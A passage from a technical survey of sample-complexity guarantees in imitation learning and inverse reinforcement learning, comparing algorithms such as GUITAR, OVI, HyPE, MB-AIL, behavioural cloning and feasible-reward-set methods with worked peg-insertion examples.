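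They also acknowledge that the analysis doesn't account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake. The H²ε term is the same for a wrong step off a cliff, which nothing can undo, as for one on flat ground, where the learner can often walk back. Analyses of algorithms that can query the expert, such as DAgger, often include a measure of how well the expert could correct an arbitrary mistake by the learner. Such a measure is hard to add here because ε_Π averages over the expert's states instead of the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. The expert's ability to recover also may not be the right measure when the learner can't do what the expert does. For example, a technician might free a jammed peg by feel, which is little help to a robot arm without touch sensing.

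### When other data improve the resets

A misspecified learner can't always match the expert, so a more sensible target is the best policy in the learner's policy class, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert over all candidate rewards. Resets should then cover the states this policy visits. The learner doesn't know the policy in advance, but engineers often have recordings of weaker behaviour by the same kind of robot, such as clumsy demonstrations or undirected play. These at least show states the robot can reach.

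In the example with the two kinds of push, suppose half the resets now start from the side. The hard push then averages 5 over the resets and the soft push 8.5, so the learner chooses the soft push and earns 8 in real episodes instead of 0.

GUITAR uses the additional data only for resets. If it also used the data to choose rewards, it could learn to imitate clumsy behaviour.

The theory measures the data's usefulness with a coverage ratio, C_B. This is the largest factor by which the additional data under-represent any state that the best policy in the class visits. Let N be the number of state-action pairs from the expert, M the number from other sources, and L = ln(|Π||F|/δ). After cancelling the completeness error, which appears on both sides, the condition for the additional data to improve the guarantee is

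C_B × (1 + √(L/(N + M))) < 1 + √(L/N)

With L = 30, 100 expert pairs and 9,900 other pairs, C_B must be below about 1.47. This means that if the best policy in the class spends 30% of its time in some state, at least about 20% of the other data must come from that state. With 100 times as much of both kinds of data, the limit drops to about 1.05.

The ratio can't be smaller than 1, because one distribution can't exceed another everywhere. As the number of expert pairs grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the condition becomes impossible to meet. Under this inequality, additional data therefore helps only by making up for a shortage of demonstrations. The inequality doesn't include whether the learner can reach the expert's states, which was the main argument for adding the data. It also uses the same completeness error with and without the additional data, so it leaves out any harm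 from data in states that the policy class handles badly. The case for replacing unreachable states rests more on the reasoning in the push example and on simulated tests in which resets to reachable states sped up learning.

Additional resets also leave some losses unchanged. With few demonstrations, the reward player's estimate of the expert's score is rough, and the full bound includes the term H√(ln(|F|/δ)/N) for this error. With H = 100, 1,000 rewards, δ = 0.01 and N = 100 recorded pairs from a single episode, the term is about 34 points. The complete proof uses a measure of how well the data cover the expert's states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also sketch a version that uses the best policy in the class instead of the expert. It adds a penalty for the distance between that policy's states and the expert's, and this penalty doesn't depend on the additional data.

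### Representing the expert's values instead of its actions

If the expert is available during training, the learner can ask what the expert would do in the states the learner actually reaches. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can remove the need to represent the expert's policy. The learner then needs only a class of value functions, V, that contains the expert's. The paper's algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), isn't IRL in the usual sense because it queries the expert, but it needs only start-state access, without resets.

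An expert's values can be much simpler than its actions. For example, a technician might nudge the peg left or right depending on reflections on the table, even though either nudge works equally well. A network has to model the reflections to copy the technician's actions, but it can ignore them if it predicts values instead. Viano and colleagues construct tasks with this kind of irrelevant detail. In these tasks, any policy class that contains every possible expert is exponentially large, but a single two-dimensional class of value functions works for all of them.

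OVI uses the performance difference lemma in the opposite direction from PSDP:

J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) = Σ over h = 1, …, H of E[ Q_h(s_h, expert's action) − Q_h(s_h, learner's action) ]

Now s_h is a state that the *learner* visits at step h, and Q_h is the expert's value function. The learner never observes rewards and doesn't know this function, so it guards against every candidate in V, much as IRL guards against every candidate reward. For each time step, starting with the first, it does the following:

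1. Run the policies already learned for earlier steps, and ask the expert for its action in the state reached. Repeat this many times.
2. Choose the candidate value function under which the expert's answers look most superior to the current policy's actions.
3. Make the policy more likely to take the actions that this function rates highly.
4. Alternate between the second and third parts for many iterations, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

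OVI works forwards because the states at step h depend only on earlier actions, and it has already fixed the policies that choose those actions. PSDP works backwards because its values depend on later actions.

If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the number of expert queries that OVI needs to bring the gap below ε is at most of order

H⁵ × log(A) × log(|V|/δ) / ε⁴

up to further logarithmic factors. The bound on environment interactions has one more factor of H. Both are polynomial in the horizon, and the size of a policy class appears in neither.

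For H = 100 and ε = 0.1, though, H⁵/ε⁴ is 10¹⁴. A technician who answered one query a second would need about three million years. A variant, OVI+, lowers the main factor for queries to H³/ε², or 10⁸, which would still take the technician over three years, and it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts in the same way. Another variant, Q-OVI, improves the dependence on ε for both queries and rollouts, but it has to discretise the class of value functions, which is impractical for neural networks. Bounds like these are less of a problem if the expert is a program. Viano and colleagues have in mind cases such as a small language model learning from a larger one, and in their small simulated tasks OVI did better than DAgger when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

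This doesn't contradict the lower bound from Jia and colleagues, which applies when the learner knows only a policy class and has to compete with the best policy in it. OVI starts with a class of value functions known to contain the expert's and builds its own policies from them. It also assumes that the learner sees the same state as the expert and can take the same actions. An arm without touch can represent neither the technician's actions nor values that depend on touch, so OVI suits a learner whose network is too small better than one that lacks a sense or a limb. Viano and colleagues leave open what happens when the class V contains only an approximation of the expert's value function.

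### Why the reward or the recordings alone are not enough

Viano and colleagues compare what a learner can do with different kinds of knowledge. "Yes" means that some algorithm needs only polynomially many samples in the horizon, the accuracy and the logarithm of the size of the class:

| Access to the expert | Class contains the true reward | Class contains the expert's value function | Class contains the expert's policy |
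|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | No | No | Yes, behavioural cloning |
| Queries in the learner's own states | No | Yes, OVI | Yes, DAgger |

The proof behind the first column uses tasks with only two steps, and the learner knows the exact reward. As in the tree with one rewarded leaf, the learner still doesn't know which actions lead to the reward. Suppose there are X possible starting states, each with two buttons, and the correct button varies between states with no pattern. The learner has to ask the expert or press a button in one starting state after another. Viano and colleagues prove that this can take on the order of X/ε episodes, even if the learner can query the expert. For a million states and ε = 0.1, that is about ten million episodes, ignoring constants. The expert's value function avoids this work because it already includes the consequences of each button.

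The difficulty with having only recordings is that the learner may stray from the expert's path. In a small task of the kind the theorem covers, going left from the start leads to a room where every action earns 1 point. Going right leads to a room where one button earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. An expert who knows the correct button earns 1 point either way, but this one always goes left, so the recordings never show which button is correct.

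The learner has two candidate value functions, which differ only in which button they rate as correct in the right-hand room. No recording ever shows that room, so recordings cannot reveal which button is correct, but a single expert query there would. A learner that chooses actions only by their estimated values rates left and right equally. It goes right half the time, presses the wrong button in half of those cases, and loses 1/4 of a point on average.

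Behavioural cloning solves this task from one demonstration because it copies the left turn. Viano and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that covers every method that uses only recordings. It uses tasks with many possible starting states, so that a demonstration from one doesn't reveal the expert's choice in the others. There are still only two value functions in the class and two steps in the task, but the learner needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations. Recordings can be enough for a value-based learner if an optimal expert's behaviour covers the state space well, but Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

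## Guarantees that need no resets

A robot arm that starts every attempt from its home pose can't use expert resets. Hybrid algorithms compensate by using both the demonstrations and the learner's own experience in policy search. Exploration-based algorithms deliberately visit unfamiliar states, and behavioural cloning skips interaction. All three approaches replace resets with assumptions about what the learner can represent, and some of those assumptions are as hard to meet as resets are to provide.

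### HyPE learns values from both kinds of data

The convergence proof by Ren and colleagues accepts any policy search that keeps up with the expert on average. Their algorithm HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation) uses a search that learns a value function Q(s, a), a prediction of the future reward after taking action a in state s. In each round, HyPE updates the reward with a no-regret rule and then repeats the following M times:

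1. Run the current policy from the ordinary start and add the episodes to a pool, together with equally many demonstrations.
2. Fit Q to the pool. The target for each recorded step is the current reward plus the highest value that Q predicts in the next state.
3. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

An ordinary search would learn nothing about insertion until the arm inserted a peg by luck. HyPE's pool contains successful insertions from the start, so updates to Q can carry the reward back along the expert's path from the seated peg to the home pose. HyPE therefore needs the expert's actions, which PSDP does not.

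After K rounds, the guarantee is

J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ O(H²/√M) + H × (reward regret)/K

With about H² inner steps, the gap grows only linearly with H, so Ren and colleagues conclude that this many steps are enough to avoid compounding errors. But a gap of order H is as large as the total reward. Reducing the gap to a tenth of the maximum reward takes about 100H² inner steps if the hidden constant is 1, or a million steps at H = 100. With one five-second episode per step, the peg robot would need 58 days for each new reward.

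The bound also rests on two assumptions. The first, *Bellman completeness*, requires that for any Q in the class of value functions, the class also contains the fitting target computed from Q, which is the current reward plus the average, over next states, of the highest value that Q predicts there. If each candidate's values are linear in the peg's distance from the hole, with one line per action, the higher of two lines with different slopes has a bend where they cross, so the targets generally fall outside the class. In IRL, the condition has to hold for every reward that the outer step might choose.

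*Bilinear rank* limits how often the learner can run into new errors. It is the rank of a grid with a row for each candidate value function f and a column for each candidate g. Each entry is the average gap between g and its own target, over the states and actions reached at a given time step by the policy that acts greedily on f. The rank is the largest number of rows such that none is a linear combination of the others. If it is 10, the results for 10 suitably chosen policies determine the results for all the others.

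The tree with one rewarded leaf fails this second condition. A class that is Bellman complete for every leaf reward must include a candidate for each leaf. Each candidate's greedy policy goes to a different leaf, so the rank is about A^H. HyPE's bound is therefore not useful for the tree, although behavioural cloning solves it from one demonstration. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that HyPE's efficiency depends on the hybrid algorithm it uses and that proving an advantage requires strong assumptions.

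### HyPER resets inside a learned model

Ren and colleagues' other algorithm, HyPER (Hybrid Policy Emulation with Resets), gets its resets from a simulator that it learns for itself. Each round has four parts:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of ordinary episodes.
2. Update the reward to separate these episodes from the demonstrations.
3. Update a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, on an equal mixture of learner and expert data.
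4. Improve the policy inside the model, starting from expert states at randomly chosen time steps.

The robot moves only in the first part, to show how the current policy behaves. All the trial and error happens in the model. Without resets, searching the model could still take computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. Resetting the model to expert states prevents this, as it does in a real simulator.

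The model's training data must include both the demonstrations and the arm's own attempts. If the model learned only from demonstrations, it might predict that a badly tilted peg slides in smoothly, because the technician never tilted one. The policy would learn to exploit that mistake. Once the real arm tries this and jams, the failed episode is added to the data, and training on it corrects the model.

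HyPER's guarantee is

J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ (ε_π + 2√ε_M)H² + H × (reward regret)/K

where ε_π and ε_M are the average regrets of the policy updates and the model updates. The square root makes model error expensive. At H = 100, keeping the model's contribution below 10 points requires ε_M to be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the average regret falls as 1/√K, that takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ rounds, and if it falls as 1/K, about 4 million. Contact between a peg and a rim is also hard to model, because a tiny change in angle can decide whether the peg slides or sticks.

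HyPER is more attractive when several tasks share the same dynamics, and Ren and colleagues recommend it for this case. For example, a home robot that has learned a model of how the objects in one kitchen behave can reuse it for a new chore.

### Exploring on purpose

HyPER learns about the dynamics only in places the learner or the expert visits. Some algorithms for *adversarial imitation learning*, a common name for methods based on the game between reward and policy, deliberately look for unfamiliar states. One is Li and colleagues' MB-AIL (Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning). After every episode, it updates the reward with a no-regret rule and keeps all the dynamics models that explain the data almost as well as the best one. It then searches all policies and all the remaining models for the pair with the highest predicted total reward, and runs that policy next.

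This is known as *optimism*. If the arm has never pressed the peg against the left side of the rim, some surviving model may predict that the peg would slip in. MB-AIL then tries that move. Either the prediction is right and the learner has found something useful, or the failure eliminates the model. However, searching over policies and models can be very hard computationally. Li and colleagues assume a planner that can do it, and suggest an ensemble of learned models as a practical substitute.

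The table below gives demonstration and interaction counts from Li and colleagues' comparison, for a total reward of at most 1 and a gap of at most ε. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. L_F, L_P and L_Q are the logarithms of the numbers of candidate rewards, dynamics models and value functions. σ² is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy and candidate reward, and σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate reward. The last column is a rough calculation for H = 200, ε = 0.1, S = 1,000, A = 2, both dimensions equal to 10, all three logarithms equal to 30 and both variances equal to their maximum of ¼.

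| Setting | Algorithm | Demonstrations | Interaction (episodes) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small environment, deterministic expert | MB-TAIL | √H S/ε | H S²A/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Dynamics linear in d features | BRIG | d/ε² | H²d³/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Dynamics a mixture of d known models | OGAIL | Hd²/ε² | H²d³/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| General classes, no dynamics model | OPT-AIL | L_F/ε² | H²d_E(L_F + L_Q)/ε² | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
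| General classes, with a dynamics model | MB-AIL | σ_E² L_F/ε² | σ²d_E L_P/ε² | 7,500 |

At ten seconds per episode, 7,500 episodes take less than a day, while 4 billion take over a thousand years. MB-AIL's count depends on H at most logarithmically, partly because MB-AIL assumes that the rewards and dynamics are the same at every time step. OPT-AIL allows a different reward at each step.

The example favors MB-AIL because 10 is an optimistic value for d_E, the *eluder dimension*. For MB-AIL, this is roughly the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which, at every pair, a model that was accurate on all the earlier ones can still be wrong. (The papers define d_E somewhat differently, so the last two rows are only loosely comparable.) In the tree, if the learner doesn't know where any branch leads, its model can be wrong about each new branch, and d_E is exponential in the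 horizon. Deliberate exploration is efficient only in environments where the learner can use experience in some states to predict a lot about the others.

Li and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations and σ²L_P² × e^(−n)/ε² episodes, where n is the number of demonstrations. They prove this using a hard environment in which the first action either preserves the chance of a reward for the rest of the episode or sends the learner to a dead end. They conclude that MB-AIL's interaction count is optimal up to logarithmic factors when demonstrations are scarce.

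The theorem doesn't prove that a learner with enough demonstrations also needs 1/ε² episodes. It applies only when ε is below 1/192. If σ² is 0.1, the first bound then already requires about 3,700 demonstrations, ignoring constants, and e^(−3,700) is effectively zero. The theorem has another term that shrinks more slowly as n grows, but it is proportional to ε², so it gets smaller as the required accuracy increases.

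### Pretraining, regularisation and fast rates

Three papers from 2026 prove faster learning in some sense, but none lowers the proven number of interactions for the ordinary imitation gap.

Adversarial training often soon worsens a policy initialised with behavioural cloning. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the random initial reward. Their algorithm, CoPT-AIL, instead sets the initial reward for action a in state s to log π(a | s), where π is the cloned policy.

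This works because of a property of experts who choose actions at random but favour better ones exponentially. For such an expert, the logarithm of the action's probability equals

r(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)]

where V is the expert's expected future reward, including a bonus for randomness, and s′ is the next state. Over a whole episode the V terms cancel on average, except for the value of the first state, which doesn't depend on the policy. The substitute reward therefore gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does.

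With a random initial reward, the imitation gap has a term of at most 2H/K after K rounds. Pretraining the reward reduces this term to order CSAH²/(Kn), where C measures how much more often the cloned policy visits some state than the expert does. But the bound with policy pretraining alone has another term, of order H²√(SA/(Kn)), which pretraining the reward doesn't remove. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 2H/K is the larger term only while K is below 4n/(SAH²). With SA = 1,000 and H = 100, it would take over 2.5 million demonstrations for 2H/K to be larger even in the first round. The bounds therefore give reward pretraining little support at realistic sizes, and the evidence for it comes mainly from simulated tests. K counts rounds in which the algorithm calculates values exactly, so the theorem doesn't bound how many episodes the robot needs.

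Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add a penalty for straying from a reference policy and another for large rewards. These penalties make the objective curved, so an error near the optimum worsens it by only about the error's square. Errors that shrink as 1/√K therefore worsen it by only about 1/K. The numbers of episodes and demonstrations their algorithm needs both grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², provided the value functions are Bellman complete.

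But ε is now the gap in the penalised game. The interaction bound contains the factor 1/(τε), where τ is the strength of the policy penalty. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty can reach τH log A. Keeping its effect on the unpenalised gap below ε requires τ of about ε/(H log A). The factor then becomes H log A/ε², which removes the advantage. Zhou and colleagues caution that their rates don't carry over directly to the unpenalised gap.

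Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations needed. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that the mismatch between the learner's and the expert's episodes falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier results for IRL gave 1/√n. Their analysis assumes that the learner can find the best policy under each reward. They rely on existing exploration algorithms for this step, so the number of interactions does not change.

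### Behavioural cloning without quadratic growth

For over a decade, the standard argument against behavioural cloning was that its gap can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this often isn't so. They analysed cloning with the *log loss*, which chooses the policy that gives the highest probability to all the expert's recorded actions together. For a realisable, deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

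J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest possible total reward. If the reward is at most 1 per time step, R is at most H and the gap grows linearly. With a log term of 30, cloning needs 2,400 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the maximum reward, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000.

The proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. Let p be the chance that the learner's choice differs from the expert's at least once during an episode. If they never differ, they collect the same reward, so the gap is at most Rp. The value of p is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree, and this lets the proof avoid the usual problem with unfamiliar states. A standard result for the log loss bounds the distance between the learner's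 and the expert's distributions of episodes by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and p is at most four times that distance.

The older argument also had two steps. First, the learner errs on about a log|Π|/n share of the expert's time steps. Second, each error can ruin the rest of the episode, so the gap is of order RH log|Π|/n. Each step is tight on its own, but for log-loss cloning they can't both be tight, because an error rate that high requires the errors to cluster in a few bad episodes, and each bad episode can lose at most R.

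Linear growth depends on the policy class staying the same size as the task gets longer. This is a reasonable assumption if one network chooses the actions at every time step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic growth returns. If the expert is stochastic, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap grows as H² in the worst case, even with a single network, and Foster and colleagues prove that interaction can't remove this growth in general.

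They prove a similar limit for deterministic experts. In an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every algorithm has a gap of at least a constant times H/n for some expert and reward. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can interact freely and query the expert, and never loses more than 1 point from a single mistake. So no IRL algorithm can improve on cloning for every policy class.

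### What interaction buys when the expert is realisable

Given these results, why should the robot interact at all in IRL if the learner can represent the expert and cloning already has a gap that grows linearly with the horizon?

One good reason is having few demonstrations relative to the size of the policy class. The number of demonstrations cloning needs grows with log|Π|, which is about 22 million for a million-weight network. The number MB-AIL needs grows with L_F, the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, which may be only 30 if the reward is a simple combination of seating the peg and not pressing too hard. At ε = 0.1, MB-AIL's formula then gives about 750 demonstrations, while the cloning bound gives over a billion. Real networks learn from far fewer demonstrations than the cloning bound, so the true difference is smaller.

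Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an equivalence that explains this saving. Each candidate reward has a policy that does best under it when randomness earns a small bonus, and these policies form a class no larger than the reward class. If the environment is deterministic, cloning within this class gives the same policy as their version of IRL. IRL therefore amounts to cloning with a much smaller policy class, but to work out which policies belong to that class, the learner must know how the environment responds to actions, which it learns through interaction.

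This saving disappears if the reward class is as rich as the policy class. Noise in the environment also favours cloning. With a deterministic expert in a stochastic environment, cloning needs on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL needs σ_E² L_F/ε². Cloning only has to copy the expert's actions, but MB-AIL has to estimate the expert's average score from episodes whose scores vary by chance. With ε = 0.01 and σ_E² = ¼, cloning needs fewer demonstrations unless log|Π| is more than 25 times L_F.

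Misspecification gives a stronger reason to interact. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε₀ of the expert's time steps, the cloning bound becomes

RH × (log|Π|/n + ε₀)

up to constants, and Foster and colleagues note that this is tight in general for cloning that simply counts wrong actions. With R = H = 200 and ε₀ = 0.001, the second part is 40 points, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Interaction can reveal which disagreements matter, but the proofs that a learner will find out efficiently come mostly from algorithms with resets, such as GUITAR. Ren and colleagues only conjecture that their hybrid approach copes with an expert the learner can't represent.

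Real-valued actions cause a related difficulty in robotics. Foster and colleagues' proof for deterministic experts counts any difference between two actions as a disagreement, and two real-valued motor commands almost never match exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues in which the error of cloning with smooth policies can grow exponentially with the horizon. IRL avoids this if its reward class contains the true reward and the demonstrations give a good estimate of the expert's score under every reward in that class, though their argument again assumes that the learner can solve the game with the true dynamics.

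Recoverable mistakes help only in some cases. Let μ be the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a separate policy for each time step, DAgger has a gap of order μ log|Π|/n, compared with R log|Π|/n for cloning. If R is 200 and μ is 1, DAgger needs about 200 times fewer annotated episodes. With one network for all steps, its bound is μH log|Π|/n, which is no better than cloning's unless μ is well below 1. DAgger also needs expert queries. MB-TAIL saves demonstrations without them, but the proof covers only small environments.

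Foster and colleagues construct other tasks where interaction helps greatly, but the learner again has to query the expert. In one, the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can repair any mistake. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the repair. In another, the expert's action in a certain state would reveal which policy it follows, but the expert never visits that state on its own. An IRL learner that can't query the expert could go to that state but would learn nothing there.

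### The methods side by side

The table below compares the main methods, with rewards scaled to at most 1 per time step. The interaction column gives the number of samples needed to reduce the gap to at most a fraction g of H, the maximum total reward, omitting constants and logarithms, including those of class sizes. The last column describes how the gap grows with the horizon when the training error per step is fixed or, for cloning, when the number of demonstrations is fixed.

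| Method | Access | What the learner must represent | Interactions | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, deterministic expert | None | Expert's policy | None | Linear with one network for all steps, quadratic with separate policies |
| DAgger | Ordinary starts, expert queries | Expert's policy | μ/g episodes with one network | Linear if μ stays fixed, otherwise quadratic |
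| Standard IRL | Ordinary starts | Expert's policy, true reward | A^H in the worst case | Linear |
| MMDP | Expert resets | Expert's policy, true reward | H⁶A²/g² steps | Quadratic |
| GUITAR | Resets to expert or other states | True reward, policy class with a small completeness error ε_Π | Polynomial in H if g is above ε_Π | Linear in ε_Π, quadratic in the search error |
| HyPE | Ordinary starts | Expert's policy, true reward, Bellman-complete values with low bilinear rank | H²/g² episodes for each reward | Quadratic |
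| HyPER | Ordinary starts | Expert's policy, true reward, accurate dynamics model | One batch of episodes per round until ε_M is below g²/(4H²) | Quadratic |
| MB-AIL | Ordinary starts | Optimal policy, true reward, true dynamics with a small eluder dimension | σ²d_E/g² episodes, with σ² measured for a total reward of at most 1 | Linear |

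## Recovering the reward with a generative model

The methods described so far all return a policy. Some users want the reward function, either to understand the expert or to train a learner for a different environment, where copying the expert's actions may not work. If the factory replaces the peg arm with one that has fewer joints, the old motor commands are useless, but a reward for seating the peg gently still describes the job.

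No number of demonstrations can determine a unique reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Practical algorithms, such as maximum-entropy IRL, use a rule to choose among the candidate rewards. Since 2021, theorists have also studied how to recover the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal.

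### Four explanations for one wiggle

Suppose the peg is either tilted or aligned, and an attempt lasts two steps. The peg starts tilted. Wiggling aligns it with probability 0.7 and pushing with probability 0.1, and the expert wiggles. At the second step, the reward depends only on whether the peg is aligned. Wiggling is then optimal if

(extra reward for wiggling) + 0.6 × (extra reward for being aligned) ≥ 0

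where 0.6 is the difference between the two probabilities.

| Candidate reward | Extra for wiggling | Extra for being aligned | Left-hand side | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat the peg, with a small cost for effort | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Wiggling is fun, alignment is bad | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Seat the peg, with a large cost for effort | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | No |

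The expert's behaviour rules out the last reward but can't distinguish between the other three, even though one of them penalises alignment.

Feasibility also depends on the environment. A reward with −0.5 for wiggling and 1 for alignment is feasible, because 0.6 − 0.5 is positive. A learner that estimated that wiggling aligned the peg only half the time would replace 0.6 with 0.4 and wrongly reject this reward. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a person may prefer a treasure to a carrot but still recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach.

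For longer tasks, a formula generates the whole set:

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − (a penalty, if the expert never takes action a in state s)

Here s′ is the next state, V is any function of the state and time step that is zero after the last step, and the penalties are any nonnegative numbers. The feasible rewards are exactly those the formula gives for some choice of V and penalties. To use the formula, the learner needs to know the transition probabilities and which actions the expert ever takes in each state, but not how often the expert takes them.

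### Asking for the next state and the expert's action

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has a generative model of both the environment and the expert. The learner chooses a state, an action and a time step, and receives a sampled next state and the expert's action in the chosen state. Each request therefore uses one environment interaction and one expert query.

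The learner needs far fewer queries to the expert than samples from the environment. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given time step, so one query per state and time step is enough. Transitions are random, so the learner has to sample each of them many times. The paper's main theorems treat the expert's policy as known and count only environment samples.

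They require the estimated set to be within ε of the true one. Every feasible reward must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at every state, action and time step, and vice versa. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the peg example, the learner that used 0.4 instead of 0.6 rejected a feasible reward, but changing each of that reward's values by about 0.04 makes it acceptable to the learner. A moderate error in the probabilities therefore moves the set only slightly.

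This smoothness can disappear if the learner restricts the form of the reward. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state, so there can be no extra reward for wiggling. If wiggling aligns the peg with probability 0.51 and pushing with 0.50, a feasible reward must be at least as high for aligned as for tilted. If the learner estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51, the reward for aligned must be no higher than for tilted. A reward of 1 for aligned and −1 for tilted is then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, however small the estimation error. The paper shows the same problem when rewards must be identical at every time step, or must make the expert's action better than the alternatives by a fixed margin.

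### The lower bound and uniform sampling

Some environments require a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the transition probabilities are the same at every time step, H³ becomes H².

The factor H × S × A in the formula counts the combinations of time step, state and action, each of which the learner has to study. A small error in a transition probability can affect the reward from all the remaining steps, so the learner has to estimate these probabilities to within about ε/H, which contributes a factor of H²/ε² to the number of samples. The terms in the bracket come from two kinds of hard environment used in the proof. In the first, all the actions lead to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that reaches the good state slightly more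 often. The learner must find that action, because a feasible reward has to compensate for its advantage to keep the expert's choice optimal. This gives the log(1/δ) term. In the second, each action slightly raises or lowers the probabilities of many next states. The number of possible patterns is exponential in S, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to S.

A very simple algorithm, US-IRL (UniformSampling-IRL), matches this bound up to constants and logarithms. In each round it does the following:

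1. Sample one next state for every combination of state, action and time step.
2. Update the estimated transition probabilities.
3. Calculate an error bound for each combination, and stop if they are all at most ε.

Suppose a coarse version of the peg task has 100 states, 2 actions and 20 time steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. With the constants from the theorems, the lower bound is about 3.5 million samples and the upper bound for US-IRL is about 1.6 trillion. A simulator that generates a million samples a second would need between 3.5 seconds and 18 days. The two bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors, but here those factors make the upper bound about 450,000 times the lower one. A deterministic expert needs to answer only 100 × 20 = 2,000 questions.

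The formula gives a number nearly 100 times larger with 1,000 states than with 100. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, the number grows exponentially with the horizon.

### AceIRL acts to reduce its uncertainty

A robot that always starts from its home pose has to reach a state before it can sample transitions from it. AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, works under this restriction, but it still needs the expert to supply an action in each state it visits.

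AceIRL tracks the uncertainty for each combination of state, action and time step, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. The simplest version treats this uncertainty as a reward. It uses the transitions estimated so far to plan the policy expected to encounter the most uncertainty, follows that policy and updates the estimates. If the arm has rarely pushed from a steep angle, the planner sends it there. If no policy can reach an angle with more than a tiny probability, the algorithm can largely ignore that angle, because errors there hardly affect performance from the usual start.

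The full version chooses the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty after the next batch of episodes, counting only uncertainty that affects policies that might still be optimal. It finds this policy by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do.

Both versions need at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Lindner and colleagues prove the same bound for uniform sampling with a generative model, so their worst-case guarantee is no weaker without one. The exponent of H is higher than in the bound for US-IRL largely because ε now measures error in total reward instead of error per step. A total error of ε allows an error of only about ε/H per step, which multiplies the bound by H².

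Methods with the same worst-case rate can still need very different numbers of samples in practice. In a small simulated task with four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonable policy when it updated its plan every 50 episodes. Uniform sampling with a generative model needed 1,900. Random exploration needed about 17,800, and the simplest version of AceIRL needed about 24,200.

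AceIRL's bound also lacks the extra factor of S in the US-IRL bound, because AceIRL's definition of success is easier to meet. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) constructs pairs of problems that are identical under this definition even though their feasible rewards differ substantially. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the rewards AceIRL recovers may fall outside any range fixed in advance.

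### Learning from recordings, and exploring before choosing a reward

Zhao, Wang and Bai study a learner that can't interact with the environment. It has a fixed set of episodes, which any policy may have produced. Each recorded state has a label that gives either the expert's action there or whether the expert might take the recorded action. If the expert produced the episodes, the recordings already contain the labels.

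The algorithm RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism) estimates the transitions and the expert's actions from the data and puts these estimates into the formula for feasible rewards. It then subtracts an amount that is larger where the data are sparse. This keeps each estimated reward at or below the true reward that has the same V and the same penalties for non-expert actions.

Underestimating the reward is safer than overestimating it. If the estimate for a rarely seen state is too high, a planner may choose a policy that goes there for a reward that doesn't exist. An estimate that is too low only makes the planner avoid the state, which does no harm unless a good policy needs that state. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward is never too high, and gives some optimal policy nearly the right value in the states that policy visits, then the best policy under the estimate is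 nearly optimal under the true reward.

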